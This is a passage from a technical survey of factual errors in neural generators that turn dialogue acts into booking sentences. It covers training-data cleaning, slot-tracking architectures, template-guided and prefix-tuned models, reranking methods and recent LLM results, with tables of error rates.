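|---|---|---|
| TGen without reranking | 15.94% | 0.97% |
| TGen with its usual reranker | 4.27% | 0.12% |
| TGen with an ideal reranker | 1.80% | 0.03% |
| SC-LSTM | 31.51% | 29.37% |

Cleaning the data reduced TGen's errors by 94% without reranking and by 97% with the usual reranker. Clean data alone gave a lower SER (0.97%) than reranking alone (4.27%). The number of fully correct outputs for the 630 test inputs rose from 192 to 592 without reranking and from 496 to 625 with it. On the cleaned test set, which has more varied inputs, SER fell from 10.31% to 1.72% without reranking and from 4.05% to 0.87% with it.

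The same script cleaned the data and counted the errors, so if it misreads a phrase the same way both times, it misses the generator's error. Dušek and colleagues therefore also read 100 outputs of the reranked TGen for each version of the training data, without knowing which version each output came from. They found 22 missed slots after training on the original data and none after training on the cleaned data. Slight disfluencies also fell, from 14 to 5.

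The greater accuracy of the cleaned data may not fully explain the gain, because their inputs are also more varied. Dušek and colleagues attribute the gain to accuracy because generators trained on cleaned data also did better on the cleaned test set, which is equally varied. This argument isn't conclusive, since training on varied inputs should also help on a varied test set. They leave separating the two effects to future work.

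Cleaning the data hardly improved SC-LSTM, which still got only about 14 of the 630 outputs fully right. Dušek and colleagues suspect that it doesn't suit the E2E data because it depends on having placeholders for most values, and in the E2E data only the restaurant's name and a nearby landmark can easily be replaced by them. In experiments by Li and colleagues, SC-LSTM had an error rate of only 0.38% on data about San Francisco restaurants, where many more values can become placeholders.

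Two other studies support the link between mismatched texts and errors. In *A Simple Recipe towards Reducing Hallucination in Neural Surface Realisation*, Nie, Yao et al. (2019) used a language-understanding model to remove more than half of the mismatch in the E2E data. A plain generator trained on the cleaned data expressed the content more correctly than the best existing ensemble of generators. In *Controlled Hallucinations*, Filippova (2020) studied the generation of short biographies and attributed hallucination there mainly to poor training data. Her method estimates how much of each training text is unsupported by its source and gives the model this estimate as an extra input. After training, setting this input low yields less unsupported content, and setting it high yields more. The model could hardly learn this unless it was picking up unsupported content from the training texts.

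### Repairing only omissions or only additions

Dušek and colleagues also tried two partial repairs. One only removed input slots that the texts had omitted, and the other only inserted slots that the texts had added. Without reranking, repairing the omissions reduced SER on the original test set from 15.94% to 2.61%, while repairing the additions reduced it to 13.09%. With reranking, repairing the omissions reduced SER from 4.27% to 0.53%, and repairing the additions reduced it to 3.09%.

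Their conclusion is that repairing omissions reduced both kinds of error in the output, possibly because it also made the training examples more complex. The counts that Dušek and colleagues give for the larger cleaned test set, which has 11,547 slots, suggest a simpler explanation. These are for TGen with reranking:

| Repair to the training data | Slots added | Slots missed | SER |
|---|---|---|---|
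| None | 46 | 415 | 4.05% |
| Additions only | 6 | 374 | 3.29% |
| Omissions only | 43 | 162 | 1.86% |
| Full cleaning | 8 | 83 | 0.87% |

Each repair mainly removed the kind of error it targeted. Repairing omissions helped more overall because the generator made many more of them. Repairing omissions also seemed to reduce additions on the original test set, from 6 to about 3 out of 4,352 slots, but these counts are too small to support a conclusion.

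### Why omissions outnumbered additions

TGen, trained on the original data without reranking, missed 686 of the 4,352 slots in the original test set and added 3. Nie and colleagues also found more omissions than additions, but research on image captions, sports reports, machine translation and question answering has mostly reported additions. The mix of errors in the training texts can't fully explain why TGen omitted so much more than it added, because the hand check found nearly as many E2E texts with additions (9) as with omissions (11).

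Earlier studies suggested that models add content because they rely too much on memorised knowledge of which words go together. Dušek and colleagues tentatively suggest that a generator could learn to leave slots out in the same way. The test inputs are also longer than the training inputs, with 6.91 slots on average compared with 5.52, and many contain all eight slots in the dataset. A generator used to expressing five or six slots might stop too soon, though nobody has tested this directly.

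The counting method probably contributes too. The script can't detect an added slot when the input already has all eight, or any addition outside its list. This can't be the whole explanation, since the people who read the outputs found no additions either. More importantly, omissions that count as errors with a dialogue act are often acceptable in the related tasks. A caption doesn't have to mention every object in a picture, and a match report doesn't have to include every statistic, so researchers studying these tasks have little reason to count omissions.

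### A training loss that does not count slots

Training adjusts a generator to reduce a number called the loss. TGen and most generators like it use cross-entropy, which for one sentence is

L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, x)

Here x is the dialogue act, y_t is the word at position t in the training text, and p is the probability the generator gives that word after the correct preceding words. The loss is low if the generator gives every word of the training text a high probability.

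The formula gives every word equal weight. Suppose the correct word in the Taberna confirmation is "19:30" and the generator gives it a probability of 0.6, with most of the rest on "20:30". This adds −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 to the loss. Giving "table" a probability of 0.6, with most of the rest on "reservation", adds the same amount, although either word would do. SER counts the wrong time as an error but ignores the choice between "table" and "reservation". A plain network of this type also has no mechanism to ensure that it uses each slot exactly once.

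Li and colleagues measured the effect of this mismatch with a network that rewrites faulty drafts, trained partly with a reward for having the right set of slots. On descriptions of laptops, the error rate was 0.29%, and it rose to 0.75% without that reward. It also rose to 0.66% without a reward for copying the right parts of the draft, and to 0.49% without one for fluency, so only part of the gain is specific to counting slots.

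Another difference between training and use is exposure bias. In training, the generator always predicts the next word from a correct beginning, but in use it continues from its own words, including any mistakes. *Large Language Models Hallucination* describes how one early error can then lead to others. If a generator has written "The train leaves at 08:45" for a train that arrives at 08:45, it is likely to go on to give the actual departure time as the arrival time. A short booking sentence leaves less room for such follow-on errors than a long answer does.

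The loss seems to matter much less than the data. TGen used the same loss throughout the cleaning experiment, but its SER fell from 15.94% to 0.97%. The loss explains at most part of the remaining errors.

### Placeholders that go wrong

Delexicalisation keeps the generator from altering names and numbers, but it can also introduce errors. To prepare the training data, a program has to find each value in the text and replace it with a placeholder. If the value is "riverside" and the writer wrote "near the river", an exact search fails. The input then has a placeholder that the output lacks, so a correct description becomes a training example of an omission. The E2E organisers avoided this by using placeholders only for values that usually appear word for word. *Stochastic Language Generation in Dialogue using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) describes an early neural generator with a separate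 network to check the values that placeholders could not handle.

Placeholders also cause grammatical errors like "a Italian restaurant", which are common in generators that work only with placeholders, according to *Natural Language Generation in Dialogue using Lexicalized and Delexicalized Data* (2016). Sometimes the value itself has to change. *Generalising Multilingual Concept-to-Text NLG with Language Agnostic Delexicalisation* (2021) gives the example "there are 2 X that have free parking", where "guesthouse" has to become "guesthouses". Languages with more inflection have this problem far more often. *CLSE* (2022), a collection of names chosen for their grammatical behaviour, exposed mistakes that an ordinary list of names had barely revealed.

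Most of these are grammatical mistakes that leave the facts intact, but attempts to correct them can introduce factual errors. The multilingual system uses a second network to adjust each value to its sentence. This network sometimes replaced a value with a synonym, such as "oriental" for "east", so that the sentence no longer matched the dialogue act. *Neural Generation for Czech* (2019) reports a similar trade-off. Giving the generator the actual values led to more missed and repeated slots. Having it produce dictionary forms with grammatical tags, which a later step inflected, improved fluency but increased semantic errors.

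### Unfamiliar inputs and familiar phrases

No training set contains every combination of slots that a booking system may need to express. Kedzie and McKeown (2019) report in *A Good Sample is Hard to Find* that even elaborate generators with built-in control over content often fail on new combinations. They used a generator to produce additional pairs of inputs and texts, which they added to the training data. With this larger training set, even a simple generator that always picks the most probable next word matched the best systems in accuracy, so gaps in the original data were probably a large part of the problem.

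*Learning from Mistakes* (2020) gives examples of errors that can occur when a generator has to combine slots from two different datasets. One output omits the cuisine, the price and the location. Another describes the service, which the input does not mention. A third describes the food as "good" when the input value is "bad". Training mostly on favourable descriptions might well lead to this last mistake, because "good food" would be much more common in the training data than "bad food", but a single example can't establish the cause.

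### What carries over to large language models

A large language model usually receives the actual values and writes them out itself. This largely eliminates faulty placeholders, but nothing prevents the model from writing a wrong digit. The basic training loss has not changed much. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) lists as one cause of hallucination that the usual training objective does not explicitly penalise factual inconsistency. It adds that later training on human preferences can favour confident, coherent answers over correct ones.

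Mismatched training texts matter less if a developer only gives the model instructions, but they matter again with fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a particular task. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) compared several sets of examples for fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters. After training on E2E, the model made few errors on some of the simpler kinds of data, but it covered substantially less of the input than after training on WebNLG, a collection of facts paired with human-written texts. Two plausible reasons are the omissions in the E2E texts and their narrow subject, since they all describe restaurants.

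Mismatched examples can also come from a model. Song and colleagues trained small models on texts written by the 32-billion-parameter model. On weather forecasts, the large model averaged 2.53 errors per text without fine-tuning, and the best of these small models averaged 2.68. A company that trains a small generator on another model's replies should therefore check those replies as carefully as human-written ones.

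Models still make errors on unfamiliar inputs. Song and colleagues also tested models on five kinds of data for which they had no example texts. Another language model, GPT-5.1, counted the errors, and its ranking of the systems closely matched that of human annotators. The table gives the average number of errors per text, excluding omissions. "Fine-tuned" means trained on WebNLG.

| Model | Wikidata facts | Ice hockey | Weather | Phones | Charts |
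|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 32B, prompted | 0.45 | 0.63 | 2.53 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3 32B, fine-tuned | 0.09 | 0.02 | 1.86 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, prompted | 0.74 | 1.38 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, fine-tuned | 0.37 | 1.49 | 16.66 | 2.16 | 2.61 |

Fine-tuning helped both Qwen models with Wikidata facts, which resemble the WebNLG examples. With weather data, which do not, it nearly tripled the small model's errors, while the large model still improved. The Wikidata results are the best guide to booking sentences because their inputs are the shortest, though still several times longer than a typical dialogue act. GPT-4.1 made about one error in every eight Wikidata texts, but it dates from 2025 and stronger models have appeared since.

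Learned associations can also override what a prompt states. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of a user who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because short distances usually go with walking, although the car has to get there too. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, models from four companies had error rates between 3.6% and 36.4%. On 2,925 questions about similar scientists, the range was 2.5% to 37.2%. Models often chose the wrong person even though they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

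Hu and colleagues explain this with an inequality, here in simplified notation:

P(habitual answer) / P(correct answer) ≳ (f_h / f_c) × (c_h / c_c)

The first fraction on the right compares how often the training text contained the habitual pattern (f_h) and the correct one (f_c). The second compares how strongly each pattern predicts its own answer. If the habitual pattern is much more frequent, the wrong answer is more probable. However, the derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two patterns. This assumption is a poor fit for a generator given a dialogue act, because the act states the value and the model only has to repeat it. The questions were also designed to elicit errors. Error rates for booking sentences should therefore be much lower, and the model probably errs most often on unexpected values, such as bad food in a restaurant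 description.

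## Generators built or trained to keep to the slots

A generator that writes one word at a time has no built-in record of which slots it has already expressed, and the usual training loss does not require one. In 2015, Wen and colleagues added such a record to a network called the semantically conditioned LSTM (SC-LSTM), which was still a common baseline in 2022. Later methods mostly change the network's input or training rather than its architecture.

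### A gate for each slot

An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a network that writes a sentence word by word while updating a memory. Wen and colleagues added a second vector, d, which works like a list of what remains to be said. It starts with a 1 for the act type and for each slot in the dialogue act, and a 0 for everything else. At each step the network updates the list:

r_t = σ(W_wr w_t + α W_hr h_{t−1})

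d_t = r_t ⊙ d_{t−1}

Here w_t is the latest word and h_{t−1} is the network's previous internal state. The two W matrices hold learned weights, α is a constant, and σ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. The vector r_t, called the reading gate, has one value for each entry of d, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. A gate value near 1 keeps a slot on the list, and a value near 0 removes it. No gate value exceeds 1, so a slot that has left the list cannot return.

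The list then feeds into the memory, c_t:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ ĉ_t + tanh(W_dc d_t)

The first two terms are the ordinary LSTM update, in which f_t controls how much old memory stays and i_t controls how much new content ĉ_t enters. The added third term lets the slots still on the list influence the choice of the next word.

The table shows how the list would ideally change for the act `inform(name=Taberna, area=centre, kids_allowed=no)`. It omits the entry for the act type. In practice, the values are rarely exactly 0 or 1.

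| Sentence so far | name | area | kids_allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `$NAME$` | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `$NAME$` is in the `$AREA$` | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `$NAME$` is in the `$AREA$` and does not allow children | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third slot shows why the gate has to be learned. An earlier generator by the same group used a fixed rule that marked a slot as expressed once its placeholder appeared, but "does not allow children" contains no placeholder. A learned gate can be trained to respond to such phrases.

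### The penalties and what they miss

SC-LSTM's training loss adds two terms to the usual cross-entropy. In the notation of *Natural Language Generation in Dialogue using Lexicalized and Delexicalized Data*, which uses the same loss, it is

L = −Σ_t y_t · log p_t + ‖d_T‖ + Σ_t η ξ^‖d_t − d_{t−1}‖

The first term is the cross-entropy, where y_t marks the correct word and p_t gives the predicted probabilities. The second term measures what is left on the list after the last word, T. If the entry for children is still 1 when the training sentence ends, this term adds 1 to the loss, about as much as giving one correct word a probability of 37%.

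The third term, with η = 0.0001 and ξ = 100, discourages the network from removing several slots at once. If ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector, removing one slot adds 0.01. Removing three slots one at a time therefore adds 0.03, while removing all three in one step adds about 0.29. Without this term, the network could avoid the second penalty by emptying the list in one step, regardless of what the sentence said.

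Neither penalty depends on which words are generated. If the three slots left the list one after another during "is a nice place", both penalties would be as low as for a perfect sentence. Only the cross-entropy links the gate to the right words, because the network predicts the rest of a sentence better if the list still shows the slots yet to be mentioned. This link is weaker for slots with few training examples, where Wen and colleagues found gate errors. Training texts that omit slots probably weaken it too, because the second penalty then pushes the network to cross off a slot that the text never mentions. SC-LSTM did very badly on the noisy E2E restaurant data, although its dependence on placeholders may be the main reason.

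The penalties also apply only during training. When the generator runs after training, an unexpressed slot makes some words more likely, but nothing stops the network from ending the sentence early or adding a slot that isn't in the act. Wen and colleagues therefore generated 20 candidates for each act and kept the five that ranked best, with slot errors heavily penalised in the ranking. The table gives the remaining error rates on data about San Francisco.

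| Generator | Restaurants | Hotels |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM without a gate | 1.79% | 1.93% |
| LSTM with the crossing-off rule | 0.63% | 1.53% |
| SC-LSTM | 0.62% | 0.78% |
| SC-LSTM with two layers | 0.46% | 0.41% |
| Handwritten rules | 0% | 0% |

The learned gate halved the error rate for hotels compared with the rule, but made no difference for restaurants. These error rates cover only slots with placeholders, so they do not show whether the gate helped with yes/no slots, where Wen and colleagues most expected it to. Human judges also rated, on a scale up to 3, how completely the sentences expressed the act. The two-layer version scored 2.58 and a simpler network with the crossing-off rule scored 2.53, a difference that was not significant.

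*Interpretable NLG for Task-oriented Dialogue Systems with Heterogeneous Rendering Machines* (Li and Yao, 2020) takes the idea of specialised parts further. It divides slots into those a sentence repeats word for word, those with values such as yes or no, and those that writers tend to reword, such as a price range. At each step, the generator chooses one of three components, which copy a value, word a slot freely, or supply ordinary words such as "is". A developer can therefore see which slot each phrase came from. On descriptions of televisions, the error rate was 0.70%, compared with 2.31% for SC-LSTM. A version that blended the three components, and so lost this traceability, had a slightly lower error rate of 0.51%.

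### Rewriting a plain template sentence

A gate has to learn what each slot means from examples, so it is of little use for slots missing from its training data. Kale and Rastogi (2020), in *Template Guided Text Generation for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, avoided this problem by putting the meaning into the input. A simple template first turns each part of the act into a sentence, so `inform(restaurant=Opa!)` and `inform(cuisine=greek)` become "How about the restaurant Opa!. The restaurant serves greek food." T5, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, then rewrites these sentences as one natural reply. It only has to learn to merge sentences, a skill that carries over from one service to another.

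The templates do not have to read smoothly, because T5 corrects plurals and sentence flow. Most services need 15 to 30 templates, and this total grows with the number of slots rather than the number of slot combinations. The templates also express the act type in words. The template for a successful taxi booking is "Your ride is booked and the cab is on its way", so the model does not have to infer from a label whether the booking is complete.

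Kale and Rastogi tested the method on the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, using a small T5 with about 60 million parameters. They compared it with the same model given the bare slots and values. These are some of the outputs for slots that did not occur in training:

| Content of the act | From bare slots and values | From template sentences |
|---|---|---|
| The flight is nonstop | "is not stop" | "It's a direct flight" |
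| The rental car has insurance | "with a reassurance" | "with an insurance" |
| A named person acted in the film | "The movie is directed by" that person | That person "acted in the movie" |

The last mistake probably arose because the training data had a slot for directors but none for actors. Template input prevents it by supplying the verb.

The slot error rate barely reflects such mistakes. Of the replies generated from bare slots, 0.7% had a wrongly copied value in unfamiliar domains and 1.1% in familiar ones, yet human raters found the replies less informative in unfamiliar domains (2.36 out of 3, against 2.57). Replies generated from templates scored about 2.55 in both, slightly above the human-written replies. Kale and Rastogi warned that a perfect slot error rate may not mean factual accuracy.

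Templates also reduce the amount of training data needed. With 80 example dialogues per domain, the template method had an error rate of 0.5%, lower than the 1.0% for bare slots with the full training set, which is about 20 times larger. With only five dialogues per domain, the template method's error rate was 3.6%. With the full training set, templates reduced the error rate in familiar domains from 1.1% to 0.4%. On MultiWOZ, which has far fewer slots, the error rate was higher with templates (1.85%) than without them (1.27%).

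In a narrow enough domain, a neural generator can be as reliable as templates without any such help. In *How to Make Neural Natural Language Generation as Reliable as Templates*, Elder, O'Connor and Foster (2020) argued that reliability matters more than variety in this task and trained a generator accordingly. It expressed the content correctly in 100% of cases on the E2E data, as did a template system. Those data cover one domain with eight slots, whereas a general assistant must handle services its generator has never seen.

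### Fine-tuning and prefix tuning

A generator given template sentences as input can still fail to express a slot in an unfamiliar domain. In *Schema-Guided Semantic Accuracy*, Chen and colleagues trained T5 on such input using either fine-tuning or prefix tuning. Fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights. Prefix tuning leaves them unchanged and trains a small set of extra vectors inserted at every attention layer, where the model relates words to one another. Earlier work had suggested that prefix tuning works better than fine-tuning on unfamiliar data.

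The table shows the slot error rate and the share of replies that passed an entailment check, which also covers yes/no slots. Unseen domains have no training examples.

| Training method | SER, seen | SER, unseen | Faithful, seen | Faithful, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.05% | 0.00% | 98.6% | 88.7% |
| Prefix tuning | 0.91% | 0.23% | 98.7% | 97.0% |

In unseen domains, prefix tuning reduced the share of unfaithful replies to 3%, from more than 11% with fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model still had an overall pass rate of 97.3%, because only about an eighth of the test cases came from unseen domains.

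The cause must be the training method, since the two models had the same input and checker. A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning on familiar services overwrites some of the general language ability T5 needs to put a new yes/no slot into words. Prefix-tuning leaves the weights unchanged and so preserves that ability, but it seems to make copying less exact, as the prefix-tuned model got far more names, times and other literal values wrong. This is a drawback for a booking service, where a wrong time does more harm than an unmentioned luggage option. The two models make different mistakes, so choosing between their outputs for each act gave better results than using either model alone.

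### Pretraining on acts and sentences

Peng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-shot Natural Language Generation for Task-Oriented Dialog*, tried to make a model good at verbalising dialogue acts in general before adapting it to a new domain. They built their generator, SC-GPT, from the 345-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. They trained it first on about 400,000 pairs of dialogue acts and sentences from existing datasets, then on about 50 examples from a new domain that those pairs did not cover. They estimate that labelling 50 sentences takes about five hours.

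They tested the result on seven domains, where few of the test acts had a counterpart among the 50 examples. The table also includes a result from *Language Models as Few-Shot Learner for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2020), which prompted the largest GPT-2 with ten examples and did not train it further.

| Generator | Restaurants | Trains | Attractions | Average of seven domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
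| SC-LSTM | 48.0% | 189.9% | 367.1% | 120.4% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 13.5% | 19.3% | 21.1% | 13.7% |
| SC-GPT | 3.9% | 7.7% | 12.7% | 5.4% |
| GPT-2, ten examples in the prompt | 46.4% | 62.4% | 50.9% | 42.6% |

Error rates can exceed 100% because redundant slots count as errors, and SC-LSTM often produced more unwanted slots than the act contained. Fifty examples are far too few to train its gates. For restaurant acts that did not occur among the 50 examples, training on the 400,000 pairs reduced the error rate from 17.4% for GPT-2 to 5.0% for SC-GPT.

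One of the test acts describes a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The fine-tuned GPT-2 left out the memory and added that the laptop "is used for business computing", whereas SC-GPT expressed all the slots and nothing else. In another test, GPT-2 confirmed a restaurant reservation "for 10 minutes", although the act gave no duration.

For each act, Peng and colleagues generated five sentences with SC-GPT and kept the one with the fewest slot errors, using the same measure they reported, so the published error rates are lower than a single attempt would produce. SC-GPT's advantage over GPT-2 also nearly disappears with enough training data. When both were trained on all of MultiWOZ, GPT-2 scored 87.7 and SC-GPT 88.4 on a measure of whether replies contain the right names, times and other values.

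### Rewards for being understood

All of these generators learn by imitating example sentences. Ohashi and Higashinaka (2022), in *Adaptive Natural Language Generation for Task-oriented Dialogue via Reinforcement Learning*, added a stage that rewards a sentence if a listener can recover the dialogue act from it. The listener is a language-understanding model. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a dialogue act A from the training data.
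2. Generate a sentence U from it.
3. Have the listener predict an act, A′, from the sentence alone.
4. Compare A′ with A and adjust the generator to make well-understood sentences more probable.

The reward is

R = F1(A, A′) × (average rarity of the recovered parts) − β log(π(U|A) / ρ(U|A))

F1 is 1 if the two acts match exactly and 0 if they have nothing in common. The rarity factor gives uncommon acts more weight than greetings. In the last term, π is the probability of the sentence under the current generator and ρ is its probability under the generator before this stage. With β = 0.1, this term keeps the generator from producing odd language that only the listener can interpret.

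Each part of an act consists of an intent, a slot and a value, so the reward also depends on the act type. If the generator words an offer to book Taberna as a completed booking and the listener understands it that way, every part has the wrong intent and F1 is 0. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) similarly considers classifying generated sentences by dialogue act to evaluate their quality.

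The extra training raised the listener's accuracy on MultiWOZ from 79.7% to 87.8%. Accuracy here is the share of correct parts among all parts in either act. The training also helped in simulated noise, where a program replaced words with ones a speech recogniser had mistaken them for. In the loudest condition, accuracy rose from 48.7% to 54.2%. For a listener trained only on sentences with beginner-level vocabulary, accuracy rose from 65.3% to 83.0%.

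Much of this gain has little to do with faithfulness. The original generator produced "charlie chan is a cheap restaurant and the postcode is cb21db", which gives every value correctly, but the listener classified it as information instead of a recommendation. The retrained generator started with "I recommend charlie chan". The listener also mistook a question about where a taxi should start for one about a train, which the new wording, "Where would you like to be picked up", corrected. Across the test set, the listener's recognition of this taxi question rose from 14.5% to 90.4%.

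Ohashi and Higashinaka acknowledge that people would not have had these problems, but left tests with people for later work. The reward can also miss additions. If the listener has no slot for seating, a sentence with an invented terrace table leads to the same predicted act as one without it and earns the same reward, apart from the small β term.

### Current models without examples from the domain

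In 2020, GPT-2 made errors in more than 40% of slots when prompted with ten examples, so it needed extra training. By 2024, open models with seven billion parameters wrote fluently from unfamiliar data without training examples, but 76% to 86% of their texts contained at least one error, according to an earlier study that Song and colleagues cite. In Song and colleagues' own tests, GPT-4.1 made about one error per eight Wikidata texts without a gate or special pretraining.

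Small models still need help with a new domain, and Song and colleagues provided it without human-written texts from that domain. They started with 100 inputs per domain. A program made more by keeping only some of the facts in each one and by altering details in others. A 32-billion-parameter model, already fine-tuned on general facts and texts, then wrote a text for every input, and they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the results. For Wikidata, this turned 100 inputs into about 65,000 training examples.

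The best overall version of the small model averaged 0.10 errors per text on Wikidata facts, 0.03 on ice hockey, 0.36 on charts and 0.87 on phones. GPT-4.1 made more errors on all four, though the difference on Wikidata was tiny. On weather forecasts, which condense thousands of words of data, the small model averaged 4.47 errors and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.76. The errors were mostly wrong facts. Claims that the input could neither confirm nor refute averaged 0.05 per text across the five domains, compared with 0.53 for the same small model without this training. The trained model's texts also covered more of the input, so it did not reduce these claims by saying less.

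Small models trained on 100 real inputs per domain, plus new inputs made from them, did better overall than those trained on 500 real inputs per domain. Song and colleagues suggest that inputs with fewer facts are easier for the large model to describe correctly, which gives the small model cleaner examples. The approach should suit dialogue acts well. A booking with five slots has 31 non-empty subsets, and training on all of them would cover the unfamiliar combinations that caused trouble for earlier generators.

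There is therefore little reason today to build a special network like SC-LSTM, because a large model can verbalise an unfamiliar act from a prompt, and a small one can learn to do so from the large model's texts. Preparing the input carefully probably still helps, because any model has less to interpret in a sentence such as "It is a direct flight" than in `is_nonstop=True`. But neither prompting nor training guarantees that a particular booking confirmation will give the right time.

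## Choosing among candidate sentences and repairing them

A booking system can check a sentence before sending it. If the generator produces several sentences for the same dialogue act, the system can send the one that best matches the act, which is called reranking. It can also rewrite a faulty sentence. Both methods work with almost any generator, but they can only correct errors that the check detects.

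### Scoring each candidate

Reranking has four steps:

1. Generate several candidate sentences for one dialogue act.
2. Estimate which slots and values each candidate expresses.
3. Lower a candidate's score for every mismatch with the act.
4. Send the candidate with the highest score.

Wen and colleagues used the score

R = −(F_f + F_b + λ · ERR)

F_f is the generator's loss on the sentence, which is low if the sentence is probable. F_b is the corresponding loss of a second network that processes the sentence backwards. ERR is the placeholder-based slot error rate, which can't handle yes/no slots. λ is a large constant, so a slot error usually outweighs any gain in fluency.

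*Sequence-to-Sequence Generation for Spoken Dialogue via Deep Syntax Trees and Strings* (Dušek and Jurčíček, 2016) replaced the placeholder count with a trained classifier. This is the reranker in TGen, the generator from the data-cleaning experiment. For every act type and slot-value pair in the training data, the classifier decides whether a candidate expresses it, producing a row of ones and zeros. A second row shows which of these the input act contains. TGen counts the positions where the two rows differ (the Hamming distance), multiplies the count by 100, and subtracts the result from the candidate's log-probability.

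Suppose the act is `inform(name=Taberna, food=Spanish, area=centre)`. With invented log-probabilities, the scores might be:

| Candidate | Log-probability | Mismatches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Taberna serves Italian food in the centre." | −2.0 | 2 (Spanish missing, Italian added) | −202.0 |
| "Taberna serves Spanish food." | −2.5 | 1 (centre missing) | −102.5 |
| "Taberna serves Spanish food in the centre." | −3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |

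TGen chooses the least probable sentence because it is the only correct one. With a penalty this large, TGen in effect ranks candidates by their mismatches and uses probability only to break ties.

Dušek and Jurčíček trained TGen on a small set of restaurant acts and counted the errors in 42 of its sentences by hand:

| Method | Errors |
|---|---|
| Most probable next word at each step | 37 |
| Beam search with 100 candidates, no reranking | 32 |
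| Reranking of 5 candidates | 27 |
| Reranking of 10 candidates | 21 |
| Reranking of 100 candidates | 19 |

Searching for a more probable sentence did little by itself to reduce errors. In a version of TGen that generated syntax trees, it raised the number of errors from 20 to 28, and reranking then reduced them to 19. Most errors in the ordinary version were confusions between similar values, such as saying that a French restaurant served Italian food, and TGen tended to choose the more common value. Reranking corrected the sentence about the French restaurant, but another sentence still failed to mention that a restaurant's Chinese food was takeaway.

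Juraska and colleagues used rules to find the slots. Their slot aligner searches a candidate for phrases associated with each slot. Handwritten rules link currency symbols and words such as "cheap" to the price range, and the lexical database WordNet supplies related words, so "pasta" can count as Italian food. The model's own score for the candidate is then multiplied by

s = N / ((N_u + 1) · (N_o + 1))

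N is the number of slots in the act, N_u is the number the aligner can't find in the sentence, and N_o is the number of surplus slots. For the Taberna booking, which has five slots, s is 5 for a complete sentence, 2.5 for one that omits the reference, and 1.25 for one that omits the reference and adds a surplus slot. This penalty is far milder than TGen's. If the model's score is a probability, a sentence missing one slot is still chosen over the complete one if it is more than twice as probable.

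Juraska and colleagues took ten candidates from each of three networks. On the restaurant validation data, choosing from all 30 gave an error rate of 0.087%, compared with 0.116% for the best single network. On the test data, the rate was 0.965%, almost four times the best single network's 0.253%. That network handled the values "fast food" and "pub" more reliably than the other two, and these values were rare in the validation data but very common in the test data. Its correct sentences were presumably among the candidates, so either the aligner missed the errors in the other sentences or the penalty was too mild to stop more probable sentences from being chosen.

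### Choosing between two generators

An entailment check can replace the classifier or the aligner. In *Schema-Guided Semantic Accuracy*, Chen and colleagues used one to choose between fine-tuned and prefix-tuned versions of T5, which tend to make different mistakes. Each model produces its best sentence by beam search. The method then selects the sentence that entails more parts of the dialogue act, or the more probable sentence if they tie. This requires no human-written reply, because the check uses test sentences built from the act.

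| Generator | SER | Faithful, all domains | Faithful, unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 0.04% | 97.3% | 88.7% |
| Prefix-tuned | 0.82% | 98.5% | 97.0% |
| Choice between the two | 0.02% | 98.9% | 97.7% |

Some of the gain in faithfulness is to be expected, because nearly the same check is used to select the sentences and to grade them. SER is a more independent test. The difference between 0.04% and 0.02% on 10,000 test replies is probably only a few slots, but the improvement on the prefix-tuned model's 0.82% is substantial. The combined system keeps that model's strength in unfamiliar domains and avoids almost all of its copying errors.

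### Checking the act type as well

A reranker that checks only slots can select "I have booked Taberna for four" when the act was an offer to book. Ramirez, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Controllable Generation of Dialogue Acts for Dialogue Systems via Few-Shot Response Generation*, made the act type a separate criterion. They started from Bayes' rule:

p(y | d, a) ∝ p(d | y, a) · p(a | y) · p(y)

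Here y is the candidate sentence, d is the act type, and a is the set of slots and values. The three factors on the right correspond to whether the sentence expresses the right act type, whether it expresses the right slots and values, and whether it is fluent. For the slot factor, Ramirez and colleagues used one minus the SER computed by a script. For fluency, they used the probability that the language model GPT-2 gives the sentence.

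To classify the act type, they fine-tuned the language model BERT. Their first classifier for ViGGO, a dataset about video games, often had low confidence on generated sentences because many of them fitted none of the nine act types. They labelled another 1,000 generated sentences by hand and added a class called "other", after which the classifier had an average F1 score of 0.97. For television and laptop data, the average was 0.99, but only after they merged "inform" and "recommend", which the classifier kept confusing. They could not train an accurate classifier for MultiWOZ because its act labels are too noisy. This is a problem for booking systems, since MultiWOZ is the dataset with separate act types for offered and completed bookings.

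Ramirez and colleagues then compared several ways of combining the criteria. Some included a fourth measure, the word overlap (BLEU) between the candidate and a plain string of the act's values, such as "Taberna Friday 19:30 4". The table shows the percentage of outputs with the right act type and no slot errors. To generate the candidates, they prompted Jurassic-1, a language model with about 175 billion parameters, with ten examples.

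| Ranking method | Video games | Televisions | Laptops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply act, slots and fluency | 79.2% | 85.4% | 49.3% |
| Multiply act, slots, overlap and fluency | 78.3% | 88.2% | 57.3% |
| Apply the same four one after another, in that order | 85.6% | 98.9% | 81.0% |
| Overlap alone | 44.2% | 63.5% | 42.4% |

The ordered method first keeps the candidates with the right act type. Among these, it keeps the ones with the highest slot accuracy, then those with the highest overlap, and finally selects the most fluent.

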